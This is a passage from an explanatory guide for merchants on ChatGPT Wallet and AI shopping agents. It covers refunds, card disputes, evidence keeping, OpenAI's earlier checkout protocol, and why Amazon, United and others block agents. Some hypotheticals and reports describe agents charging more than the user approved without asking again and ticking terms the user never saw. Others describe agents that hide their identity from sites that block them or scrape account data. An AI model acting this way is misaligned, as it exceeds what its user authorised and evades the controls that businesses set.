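The token may have expired by the time the customer returns the herbs. A refund should normally still work, since the network can keep the link to the real card after the token stops working for purchases. OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover refunds to expired tokens, so the merchant may want to ask the first few refunded customers whether their money arrived.

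Returns to a physical branch can also fail if the till requires the original card, because the customer will present the plastic one and its number won't match the token. Staff should start the refund from the order on the screen instead. They also shouldn't send the money to another card or a bank account. The person asking may be a thief, and a real customer could still dispute the original charge, leaving the shop to pay twice.

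If the shop has reserved the money but not yet collected it, cancelling the reservation is simpler than issuing a refund. The customer then sees the pending charge disappear, which can look as if no refund ever came.

### Finding an order when the card digits don't match

According to Park, OpenAI's help page warns users about the different card digits, but many users won't have read it. A customer who quotes the digits of the plastic card may not have an order number either, because the dot, rather than the customer, saw the confirmation page.

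If a search by email address finds nothing, staff can search by the exact total, date and delivery ZIP code together. The total alone may not be enough in December, when the shop might sell forty of the same $66.30 gift set in a day. The customer can also look for the shop's confirmation email or ask the dot for the order number.

Some shops ask for the last four digits of the card before discussing an order, but a genuine Wallet customer would fail that check. The delivery address and a reply from the email address on the order are better checks, and staff should never ask for the full card number to verify a customer.

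If a refund doesn't arrive, the payment provider can usually supply an acquirer reference number, which identifies a Visa or Mastercard transaction as it moves between banks. The customer can give this number to the card issuer, which can use it to trace the refund without either side comparing card digits.

### How a dispute reaches the shop

When a customer disputes a charge, the card issuer files the complaint under one of the card network's reason codes. The payment provider then takes the money back from the shop, usually with a fee of $15 or more. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence within a few weeks. If the issuer rejects the evidence, the shop can sometimes ask the network for a final decision, but this is rarely worth the cost for a small purchase.

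Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* says disputes over agent purchases use the same codes as other disputes, so the customer's claim determines which evidence counts. Chargeflow sells chargeback services, but this is easy to check against the code on a dispute. Since March 2026, shops that use Shopify Payments have also been able to download the bank's memo on why it opened a dispute or decided it for the cardholder, when one is available, according to Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026).

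American Express disputes may become more common among Wallet orders. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reported on 4 December that eligible US subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro, were gaining access if they had dots and an American Express card. American Express issues the supported cards itself, so customers complain to the same company that runs the card network.

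Several parties hold records of a Wallet purchase, and the shop has only some of them.

| Record | Who holds it | Whether the shop can get it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval of the shop, items, total, card and delivery details | OpenAI | No published route; the customer may be able to share a copy |
| The product page, basket and final total | The shop | Yes, if it saved them when the dot ordered |
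| The dot's signed requests | The shop or its CDN | Yes, until one of them deletes the logs |
| The link between the token and the real card | The card network | Not the card number, but perhaps a payment account reference |
| The checks made when the user added the card | The issuer, and possibly OpenAI | Probably not |

### A defective item

Newsroom America, restating OpenAI's announcement, reports that the card's usual protections apply to disputes such as one over a defective item. If a pot of herbs arrives broken, for example, the approval record is almost irrelevant because nobody denies buying the herbs.

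The useful evidence is the customer's photograph, the product description and the emails about a return. The shop has copies of most of this. Visa's code for such a dispute is 13.3, and Mastercard's is 4853. Under both networks' rules, the customer normally has to try to resolve the problem with the shop first, and the shop bears the loss if the goods were faulty. Replacing a broken pot early is cheaper than losing the $66.30 and a fee.

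The Truth in Lending Act gives US credit card customers a separate right to raise a complaint about faulty goods against the card's issuer, if they first make a good-faith attempt to settle it with the seller. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address, and the right covers only what they still owe on that purchase. The herb set costs more than $50, but it is less clear where an online purchase takes place, so customers usually find the card networks' dispute rules easier to use.

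### A wrong item that the user approved

A user asks for the clay pots, but the dot puts the glazed ones in the basket. The approval screen shows "Herb gift set, glazed pots", and the user approves the order without noticing the mistake. The shop then sends the glazed pots, as the dot ordered.

The shop should win a dispute over an unauthorised purchase, because the customer approved this item at this price. It should also win a dispute over a misdescribed item, provided its page was accurate. That leaves the customer with the shop's ordinary returns policy, which may require them to pay return postage. The Service Terms make it hard to recover that cost from OpenAI.

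If a shop's basket calls two versions of a product "Herb gift set", the shop's position in a dispute is much weaker, because the customer can fairly argue that it misdescribed the goods. Retail Today's *Agentic Commerce and the Risk of Increasing Chargebacks* suggests that an AI's misreading of a product name or description could become a new cause of disputes. The shop's best evidence is a saved order summary that names the variant. OpenAI's record might show that the customer saw the same name, but a customer seeking a refund has little reason to share it.

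When buying a final-sale item, a dot may tick the box accepting a no-returns policy that the user never saw. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows two automated systems to form a contract even when no person reviewed the terms. That helps the shop in court, but an issuer deciding a $66.30 dispute may be more sympathetic to the customer. A shop that refuses returns should therefore say so in the item's name or beside the total, where the dot is more likely to report it to the user.

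American Express wants to catch some of these mistakes before payment. Its Intent Intelligence Framework is meant to verify that a transaction matches the customer's preferences and limits, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). That could catch a $200 order from someone with a $100 budget. It would be less likely to catch a pot in the wrong colour, unless the agent passes on that detail of the user's request.

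### A charge above the approved total

Suppose the shop adds its $4.95 delivery charge after the user has approved $66.30, and the dot pays $71.25 without asking again.

OpenAI's record shows $66.30 and the issuer's shows $71.25. The shop knows only what it charged, so it may not realise anything is wrong until the customer complains. Visa handles incorrect amounts under code 12.5 and Mastercard under 4834. These disputes normally cover only the difference, here $4.95. The shop should win if it can show that its page displayed $71.25 before the dot submitted the order, but it will lose if the page displayed $66.30 and it then charged more.

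A customer who approved only $66.30 might instead dispute the whole $71.25 charge, arguing that they never authorised that purchase. The opposing argument is that the dot was still acting for the customer and made a mistake about the price. It isn't clear which argument an issuer would accept. A shop that gets such a complaint would do well to refund the $4.95 difference at once, since the dispute fee alone would be about three times as much.

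The Truth in Lending Act also treats a charge in the wrong amount as a billing error. The customer has 60 days from the statement to report it in writing, and the issuer must resolve it within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. The customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

### A purchase the cardholder denies

Purchases that the cardholder denies making pose the greatest risk to the shop. Visa classifies these disputes under reason code 10.4 and Mastercard under 4837. A shop that accepts a card online without a further check normally bears the loss, while a successful 3-D Secure check generally shifts it to the card issuer. The launch coverage does not indicate that a fingerprint scan in ChatGPT also shifts the loss.

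#### What US law counts as unauthorised

The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. In practice, cardholders usually owe nothing, because the card networks have zero-liability policies and the law doesn't let an issuer charge the cardholder when someone orders goods remotely with only a card number. If the issuer sues, it has to prove that the cardholder authorised the use.

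The Act counts a use as unauthorised only if it meets three conditions:

- someone other than the cardholder used the card
- that person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use it
- the cardholder received no benefit from it

A thief who takes over a ChatGPT account and buys herbs for himself meets all of these conditions, while a user who approved the purchase and forgot about it meets none. A dot that buys something without approval is harder to classify, because the law refers to a "person" and Regulation Z, which implements the Act, leaves the question of authority to state or other applicable law. A court would have to decide whether giving an agent a card and a shopping task also gives it apparent authority for purchases it makes by mistake.

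The $50 limit also covers business credit cards, except for some companies that issue cards to ten or more employees. The billing-error rules don't cover business purchases, so holders of American Express small business cards, which Wallet now accepts, may have to rely on American Express's own policies in a dispute over price.

The law limits what the issuer can collect from the cardholder, but it doesn't protect the shop. The card network's rules let the issuer recover the money from the shop.

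#### Visa's history rule

Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 gives shops a fairly strong defence against customers who falsely deny making a purchase. Under the rules Visa introduced in 2023, a shop could defeat a fraud claim by showing two earlier purchases on the same card, each between 120 and 365 days old, that the customer hadn't reported as fraud. At least two details of those purchases had to match the disputed order, and one of them had to be the IP address or the device.

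Purchases made by a dot are hard to defend under this rule. A regular customer's older orders came from a phone at home, while the dot placed the disputed one from a cloud computer. The delivery address and account name may match, but the rule also requires a matching IP address or device. The user's own IP address in the Forwarded header might provide that match if Visa accepts an address reported by OpenAI. Earlier orders by a dot can't be used as evidence yet, because the first Wallet purchases won't be 120 days old until 13 March 2027.

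Chargeflow reports that, since 24 October 2026, Visa has counted earlier purchases at more than one merchant. This should help a shop when a dot finds it for a customer who has never bought there, but the shop still needs details that match.

#### Honest mistakes

Some customers dispute a charge because they don't recognise it. This may be more common with dots, since the dot often picks the shop and the user sees the shop's name only briefly on the approval screen. If the herb shop trades as Green Sill but its card statements show "GS Holdings LLC", a customer could easily report fraud. The payment provider can usually change the statement name, and this costs little.

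### Whether an approval record protects the shop

Merchants worry that they will lose disputes over purchases that customers authorised. Evidora (2026), a vendor writing five months before Wallet, describes a person who sets up an agent once and leaves it to buy things. When that person disputes a charge, the merchant has plenty of evidence that the agent acted but often none that a human authorised the purchase. Evidora also reports that early merchant data show higher chargeback rates in several categories, which it attributes to this lack of evidence.

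Chargeflow argues that a shop needs separate proof of consent for each disputed order, built from the user's delegation to the agent, the approved basket and the agent's identity. Users approve each Wallet purchase separately, so evidence of their approval should exist, but OpenAI holds it. The shop can show the agent's identity from the signature and the basket from its own records, but it can't show that the user approved that basket.

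The companies behind Wallet have mostly reassured cardholders. OpenAI promises to preserve existing card protections for eligible disputes, including the customer's right to take money back from the shop. In OpenAI's announcement, published by Newsroom America, Mastercard's head of global digital commercialisation, Sherri Haymond, said agent purchases should "strengthen, not bypass" the trust in payments. In these statements, neither company promises to give shops the approval record or says that issuers must accept it. Writing about agent payments generally in June 2026, ConductAtlas similarly argued that nobody had clearly divided liability for unwanted purchases between the AI provider, the network and the issuer.

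The networks have an argument for leaving the rules alone. Issuers can recognise an agent's token, so they may be able to check the approval with OpenAI or the network before accepting a customer's claim that they didn't approve the purchase. If issuers did this routinely, many false claims would never reach a shop. There are no published figures on how often they do.

Chargeflow says agent orders also get no separate allowance in Visa's monitoring programme, which adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes and compares the total with the merchant's online card sales. Since April 2026 the US limit has been 1.5%, for merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month. A herb shop won't have nearly that many, but a large retailer could if many of its agent orders are disputed, and its payment provider may set stricter limits.

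### Evidence worth keeping

Chargeflow points out that when an agent's order arrives through a normal storefront, the only record the shop controls is its own logs. Many companies delete web logs after about a month, long before the deadline for disputes. The herb shop should copy the relevant entries into the order's file rather than keep every log for longer.

That file should include the order summary as the dot saw it, the final total, the time, the delivery confirmation and any emails. It should also include the three signature headers and the result of the signature check. OpenAI changes its signing keys, so a shop that wants to prove in March that a November signature was valid needs the public key from November, or at least a record that its CDN verified the request then. The file must not include the contents of the card form, because payment security rules forbid shops from storing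 the security code after a payment.

Shopify has begun to do some of this for its merchants. PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports that on 25 November the company announced more evidence for disputes over agent orders. Shopify also connects directly to AI shopping services, so merchants should ask whether the new evidence covers an order that a dot typed into the regular checkout.

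A shop can also collect its own evidence from the customer. Retail Today suggests adding a cancellation link to the order email and asking for extra verification on expensive orders. The email goes to the customer's inbox rather than the approval screen, so if a thief has taken over their account, the customer has a chance to object before the order ships. A lack of response proves little, but a reply asking when the parcel will arrive is good evidence that the customer knew about the order.

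## How this differs from OpenAI's earlier checkout protocol

On 29 September 2025, a little over a year before Wallet, OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced a different way to buy through ChatGPT, called Instant Checkout. Shoppers could tap "Buy" on a product, confirm the delivery and payment details, and order it without leaving the chat.

Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe. ChatGPT sent the order straight to the shop's servers, so no agent had to get past a bot filter or fill in a web form. But the shop had to build the connection that received the order.

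The first sellers were on Etsy in the US, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". In October 2025, PayPal announced it would adopt ACP, according to Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* (2026). *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had sent shoppers back to the shops' own checkouts.

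### What a shop had to build

ACP represents each purchase as a checkout session, a record on the shop's server of the basket, delivery details and order status. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* defines five requests that ChatGPT can make about a session.

| Request | What the shop's server does |
|---|---|
| Create | Opens a session for the chosen items and returns their prices |
| Update | Recalculates the order when the customer changes the items, address or delivery option |
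| Complete | Takes the payment token, charges it and creates the order |
| Cancel | Closes a session that the customer has abandoned |
| Retrieve | Returns the current state of the session |

The spec requires merchants to implement all five of these in one passage but only the first three in another.

Each reply to a create or update request must include the whole basket, with tax, delivery options, the total and any messages for the customer. Some of the sample replies break the spec's rules. One has the status `in_progress`, which isn't among the four permitted values, and gives the tax as the text "0.30", where the other samples use the number 30 to mean 30 cents.

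The shop also notifies ChatGPT when it creates an order and whenever the order changes, for example after a refund. Without these notifications, ChatGPT could tell a customer that an order was on its way after the shop had cancelled it.

This route's security differs from that of the signed browsing that dots use. ChatGPT's requests carry a key that identifies it to the shop, a timestamp and a signature that covers the request body. The browser signature that Castle recorded in 2025 did not cover the body. OpenAI also told shops to allowlist its published IP addresses, so even this route required firewall changes.

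Before going live, a shop had to demonstrate the connection in a test environment and keep logs of each request and reply. The tests covered changes of address and delivery option, a successful payment, a missing field, an out-of-stock item and a declined card. The shop also had to show that repeating a request wouldn't create a second order.

OpenAI advertised that shops already using Stripe could enable agent payments "in as little as one line of code". This covered only payments, so a shop with its own checkout software still had to build the sessions and notifications. The process was easier for Shopify merchants because Shopify supplied the connection.

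### How delegated payments worked

Instant Checkout used a delegated payment token, which lets a shop charge a customer's card within limits that OpenAI sets. Once the customer confirmed the purchase, OpenAI sent the payment details to the shop's payment provider, along with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The provider returned a token, and OpenAI passed it to the shop in the request to complete the checkout. The token also worked for only one merchant. According to PayPal's integration guide, the shop supplies its merchant ID, and OpenAI includes it in the token's limits.

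A delegated token works only with software written to accept it, whereas the token in a Wallet purchase fits an ordinary card form.

Most merchants could let their payment provider handle card details. A large merchant with its own secure card storage could receive the details directly from OpenAI, but this would probably make the connection subject to the card industry's security rules, and OpenAI could ask for proof of compliance. OpenAI planned to move entirely to network tokens as cards began to support them.

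### One basket, two routes

Suppose a customer had ordered the $59.97 herb set through Instant Checkout. ChatGPT would have opened a session with a request like this:

`POST /checkout_sessions`

`{"items":[{"id":"HERB-CLAY","quantity":1}]}`

The shop replies with the price and the status `not_ready_for_payment`, because it doesn't yet have a delivery address. ChatGPT sends the address in an update, and the shop returns its delivery options and a total of 6630 cents ($66.30). ChatGPT shows that total on its own checkout screen. The customer taps "Buy", and ChatGPT sends the payment token to the shop. The shop then runs its fraud checks, charges the card and returns the order details for ChatGPT to display.

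In a Wallet purchase, the dot works through the shop's own checkout pages instead.

| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | Build and test a connection to ChatGPT | No new connection, but possibly changes to bot filters, fraud rules and forms |
| Who displays the checkout | ChatGPT | The shop, in the dot's cloud browser; ChatGPT shows the approval screen |
| Limits on the token | Amount, expiry and merchant | Not published |
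| Data the shop receives | The order, delivery address and any buyer details needed to complete it | Whatever the form asks for, a log of the dot's visit and the user signals in the Forwarded header |
| OpenAI's fee | A "small fee", reportedly 4% for Shopify merchants | None for now |
| Typical failures | Wrong stock data, errors in the connection, declined cards | Blocked visits, mistakes in forms, rejections by fraud checks |

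#### A change in the total

Under the earlier protocol, if the customer picks faster delivery for an extra $4.95, the shop replies to ChatGPT's update with the new total of $71.25, and the customer sees it before tapping "Buy". If the shop tries to add the $4.95 afterwards, the token's maximum should stop the charge. A Wallet token may have no such limit, so the customer may have to rely on the dot to ask for approval again.

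#### A second item

Instant Checkout launched with support for only one item per purchase, so a customer who also wanted a watering can would have had to buy it separately. ACP itself accepts a list of items, so the restriction came from ChatGPT. A dot can put both items in the shop's normal basket and pay for them together.

#### A lost reply

If the connection drops just after the shop charges the card, ACP lets ChatGPT resend the complete request with the same idempotency key, a unique value that marks a repeated request as the same one. The shop then returns the existing order. A dot looking at a frozen web page has no similar protection unless the shop has built it into its checkout.

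#### The fee

Merchants using Shopify would pay OpenAI 4% of each ChatGPT checkout sale on top of Shopify's own charges. PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales* attributes the figure to a Shopify spokesperson quoted by The Information. On the herb set, the fee would be $2.40 if it applied to the pre-tax amount, or $2.65 if it applied to the full total. If the shop makes a $20 profit on the order, the fee takes at least 12% of it. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot charged nothing at the time, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026).

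OpenAI said the fee didn't affect product results and that products with Instant Checkout got no preference. But the same announcement listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors ChatGPT used to rank merchants selling the same product. A shop whose competitors sold the same product therefore had some reason to pay for the feature even if it expected few orders.

### Why OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout

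OpenAI explained the change in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026). It wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked the flexibility it wanted to offer, so merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

The Information had given a blunter explanation earlier that month, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Its source said OpenAI staff had realised that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

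Few of the million merchants OpenAI had promised ever joined Instant Checkout. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* cites The Information's count of a dozen live Shopify merchants, but adds that Shopify had put the number closer to 30 about a month earlier. Search Engine Land also attributes a figure of about a dozen to Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, but describes it as the number of merchants using AI tools, which could mean something broader than Instant Checkout.

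Sales figures are scarcer. Etsy told Modern Retail that it hadn't seen a large volume of sales, but gave no number. Walmart's Daniel Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for those that required a click through to Walmart's website.

Walmart's comparison is the best evidence available, though it isn't a controlled test. The two groups of products were different, and people willing to click through to a shop may already be more eager to buy. The comparison also doesn't show how many orders Walmart received.

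Danker explained that customers feared receiving five boxes if they bought five items one at a time, and many already had other things in their Walmart carts. In October 2025, an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the feature needed live stock information, coupons, loyalty schemes and store pick-up to be ready. Forrester was especially critical of the stock problem. ChatGPT sometimes showed sold-out items, or exclusive products that the retailer had never meant to sell there. ACP could report that an item was unavailable only after a session began, when the customer had already chosen it.

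Wallet avoids several of these problems because a dot uses the shop's real website. It can fill a basket with several items, enter a coupon and see the current stock. Loyalty schemes remain awkward when the dot isn't signed in to the customer's account. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana told Modern Retail that retailers want to show shoppers their other products, but when a dot loads the page, the customer may never see them.

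Wallet may still face a lack of demand. In a Forrester survey in March 2026, people who regularly used AI chatbots and similar tools said they used them least for completing purchases. Some of that reluctance may have come from Instant Checkout's limits, and some from a dislike of buying through AI at all. Wallet's early sales may help show how much each matters, though Pro subscribers are not typical shoppers.

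### What remains of ACP

OpenAI kept ACP after the original Instant Checkout ended. In March 2026 it extended the protocol to product discovery, so merchants could use it to share product feeds and promotions. Target, Sephora, Best Buy and four other large retailers had already connected to ACP to do this. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI would keep working on ACP with Stripe to support purchases through apps inside ChatGPT.

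OpenAI's documentation took longer to change. TechInformed found that, after the March announcement, the documentation still described Instant Checkout as available to approved partners. The July 2026 copy still included the checkout and payment instructions.

ACP's status since Wallet's launch is less clear. As Park noted, neither the playbook nor the Wallet announcement mentions it, but that doesn't mean OpenAI has retired it. Product feeds still have an optional setting for checkout through a shop's plugin, so OpenAI hasn't entirely abandoned direct connections.

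### Whether an existing integration helps

A working ACP connection gives a shop no technical advantage in accepting Wallet payments, because a dot doesn't call the session endpoints or send a delegated token. The shop's allowlist of OpenAI's IP addresses may not help either, because the shop set it up for requests from OpenAI's servers, and a dot browses from its own cloud computer.

A shop that implemented ACP properly can reuse some of that work in its web checkout, including the logic for calculating the full total before payment, checking stock at the last moment and recognising repeated orders. It may also have tidied its product data, which is still useful.

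Before switching off an old connection, the shop should check whether its session endpoints still receive requests and ask OpenAI or its commerce platform whether anything depends on them. If nothing does, closing the endpoints and revoking the API key removes an unmonitored way to place orders.

A shop that hasn't built an ACP connection doesn't need one for Wallet, though it may encounter other standards. Google launched a similar protocol in the same month as Instant Checkout, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. Shopify has since added checkout tools based on WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets an agent call actions offered by a web page directly instead of finding buttons to click. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, reports that an agent can use these tools to update a checkout and to place the order once the buyer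 confirms it. A small shop would probably do best to leave these standards to its commerce platform, as the Shopify merchants did with ACP, and spend its time on the web checkout that every customer uses.

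## Why some businesses admit agents and others block them

The playbook helps businesses that want agents' orders but block them by accident. Amazon, United Airlines and some financial firms block them deliberately. Several of their reasons make sense for a marketplace or an airline but are much weaker for a small herb shop.

### Who blocks agents, and on what grounds

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the evening of 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and that Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the site's Conditions of Use. Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses for their users should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It also complains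 that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' passwords and scrapes account data. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage.

A dot identifies itself by signing its requests, but Amazon's ban covers OpenAI's agents too. Digital Matters cites a GeekWire report that Amazon restricted shopping agents from Google and OpenAI before it blocked Muse.

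Amazon's own Buy for Me agent shops on other brands' websites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself there and lets brands opt out, which is consistent with what Amazon asks of Meta. But Amazon also has a commercial interest in the ban, because it wants customers to use its own agent, Alexa, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

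On 11 November, United changed its contract of carriage, the terms that apply to its tickets. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that the contract now bars unauthorised third-party agents from booking, changing or servicing tickets, and lets United cancel any reservation that breaks the rule. In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), United says that sharing a password with an agent can expose sensitive information, and that the agent might make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's miles. It adds that agents could break federal rules, because a person has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. The restrictions also cover agents that reach United through travel agencies and aggregators.

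The check-in rule justifies keeping agents out of check-in, but it is a poor reason to stop them booking, because a passenger could book through a dot and check in on their own phone. Cross also reports a more commercial reason, which is that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. The ban may cover more than United's reasons justify. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the broad wording could also affect tools that search for seats available with miles.

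Delta also bans agent purchases, according to Engadget reporting cited by Inquisitr. The broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan block agents too, according to Constantin's report on the Wallet launch, but the launch coverage doesn't give their reasons. The most likely reason is account security, since a mistaken transfer or share sale can be much harder to undo than a mistaken order for herbs. JPMorgan owns Chase, whose customers can add their credit cards to Wallet, so a bank can accept payments by agents and still keep agents out of its customers' accounts.

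### Who admits them

Inquisitr's roundup names no shop that says it has followed the playbook. The partners OpenAI lists are card networks, payment providers and fraud-check firms, which don't have a shop's reasons to hesitate.

Some businesses admitted agents before Wallet existed, usually with conditions. SeatGeek checks the agent's signature, and Shopify's newer checkout tools require the buyer's confirmation. DoorDash and Uber have also accepted orders from agents.

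Most shops have probably not decided whether to admit or block agents. Digital Matters advises nonprofits that most of them have no reason to block shopping agents on public pages, and that they should focus on testing whether their donation and checkout pages work.

### Customer contact, advertising and add-on sales

A customer who sends a dot for a herb set may not see the watering can the shop suggests beside it. On a marketplace that sells advertising, they don't see the adverts either. Perplexity, which makes a rival shopping agent, argued in court that Amazon cared more about lost advertising exposure than about security. Amazon disputed this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history.

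OpenAI replies that the business keeps its relationship with the customer. This is true of the sale itself, and the business still gets an email address if its form asks for one. But the customer may see only the approval screen, so this doesn't resolve the complaint about browsing.

How much this matters depends on how the business makes its money. Suppose the herb shop makes $20 on a gift set, and one in ten customers who visit in person adds a watering can that brings in another $5. An in-person customer is then worth $20.50 on average, while one who sends a dot is worth $20. If the shop blocks dots, it loses money when more than about one in 40 of the customers it turns away don't come back to buy for themselves.

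Suppose an airline makes $10 on a fare and $40 on seats and bags, and passengers who book through a dot buy half as many extras. The airline then makes $30 on each of these passengers instead of $50, so it gains from blocking dots if fewer than 40% of these passengers switch to a competitor. These figures are invented, but they show why an airline and a herb shop could reasonably make opposite choices.

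### Account security

Wallet hides the card from the dot and has the user approve every purchase, which is OpenAI's main response to security fears. Wallet does less to protect the user's account with the business. A dot signed in to an airline account might change a seat or cancel a flight without a card payment, so Wallet's approval screen would not appear. A one-way US domestic ticket bought with miles usually costs $5.60 in tax, and the user might approve that charge without noticing that the ticket also uses 25,000 miles.

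An ordinary shop can avoid most of this by letting dots check out as guests. It has less to protect than an airline, unless its accounts hold gift card balances or many loyalty points.

Unintended purchases are a separate problem. OpenAI's terms make the user pay for them. Elon Musk has promised that SpaceX will reimburse mistakes by Grok Bot, a rival agent, but Digital Matters found no published policy to that effect. Shops therefore have reason not to count on an agent's maker to settle a complaint.

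### Automated bulk buying

Bulk buying mainly worries sellers of scarce goods, such as concert tickets and limited-edition trainers. Wallet is currently a poor tool for it, because a person has to pass a security check for every order. A tout who wanted 500 tickets, at four per order, would have to approve 125 purchases. This protection will weaken if OpenAI lets users approve purchases in advance.

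Wallet may undermine limits on tickets per card because, according to Inquisitr, OpenAI has said that each payment token is specific to one purchase. The seller should also apply the limit to the customer's account and delivery address.

### Dependence on OpenAI

A business may also worry about depending on agents if they become popular. In Aviation Week, Hollister warns airlines not to "give away the keys to the kingdom" and says many hotels gave online travel agencies too much power in exchange for short-term sales. An airline that got a third of its bookings through ChatGPT would find it hard to refuse a new fee.

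Wallet ties a shop to OpenAI less tightly than that comparison suggests. The shop signs no exclusive contract, builds no connection, and can remove its firewall exception in minutes. The card networks also supply tokens to other companies' agents, so a checkout that works for a dot should work for many of its rivals. These protections limit technical dependence, but they wouldn't help much if customers had stopped looking for shops themselves.

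A small shop can't prevent this by blocking dots. When a user complained that Amazon had blocked Grok Bot, Musk told people to buy somewhere else. Digital Matters expects some of the agents Amazon refuses to go to smaller sites. A shop that sells common goods is easy to replace, while United has more bargaining power on routes where it has few competitors.

### How many orders are at stake

Few people could use Wallet when it opened, because it was limited to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. Inquisitr reports that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users on all plans by the end of the third quarter of 2026, about 8% of its weekly users.

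The available sales figures aren't yet strong commercial evidence for admitting agents. The few hundred agent orders at DoorDash and Uber are a tiny fraction of their business. AI shopping orders on Shopify have grown fifteenfold, but they may still be few if they started from a very small base. Neither figure includes the value of the orders. Instant Checkout's weak results are also discouraging, though a dot can do several things that Instant Checkout couldn't.

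Demand could change quickly. Luke Gebb of American Express told CNBC that the company wanted to start in "a contained environment" and that OpenAI could "turn up the volume" when it chose. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's payments products, expects the infrastructure to take time, though.

The cost of admitting dots is low for many shops. OpenAI initially takes no share of sales, so the shop pays only its usual card-processing fees. If the shop uses a CDN that already recognises OpenAI's signatures, it can change the setting in a few minutes. A shop that has to write its own verification code might spend $3,000 on a developer. At $20 profit per order, it would need 150 extra orders to earn that back, not counting orders from people who would otherwise have bought on their phones.

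OpenAI could start charging later, perhaps around the 4% fee reported for Instant Checkout. But it would need a new way to collect the money, because a Wallet payment goes through the shop's own payment provider and the shop may have no contract with OpenAI. Charging for advertising or better placement in ChatGPT would be easier.

### What the law lets a business enforce

A business that doesn't want agents can block them with its firewall. The legal dispute is mostly about what the business can do when an agent gets in anyway, and the leading case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity.

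#### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), before Comet's release Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

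On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported about a week later that two appeals judges had suspended the order.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, while the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the person using it, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They also feared that a broader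 reading of the law could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

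The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than hacking law. Constantin reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about how Comet reaches Amazon, the accusation could reopen the main issue, because the ruling depended on the user's computer connecting to Amazon.

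#### Why the ruling may not protect dots

A dot's browser runs on OpenAI's cloud computer, not on the customer's laptop. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents carry more legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer. A court might still decide that the customer accesses the shop because the dot acts on the customer's instructions, but the Ninth Circuit left that open. Muse also uses a cloud browser, so a lawsuit between Amazon and Meta would be a better guide to how the law treats dots.

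The ruling was preliminary. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether an agent's developer could be liable under other kinds of law. The ruling doesn't require websites to admit agents, and Amazon blocked Muse less than seven weeks later.

#### Banning agents by contract

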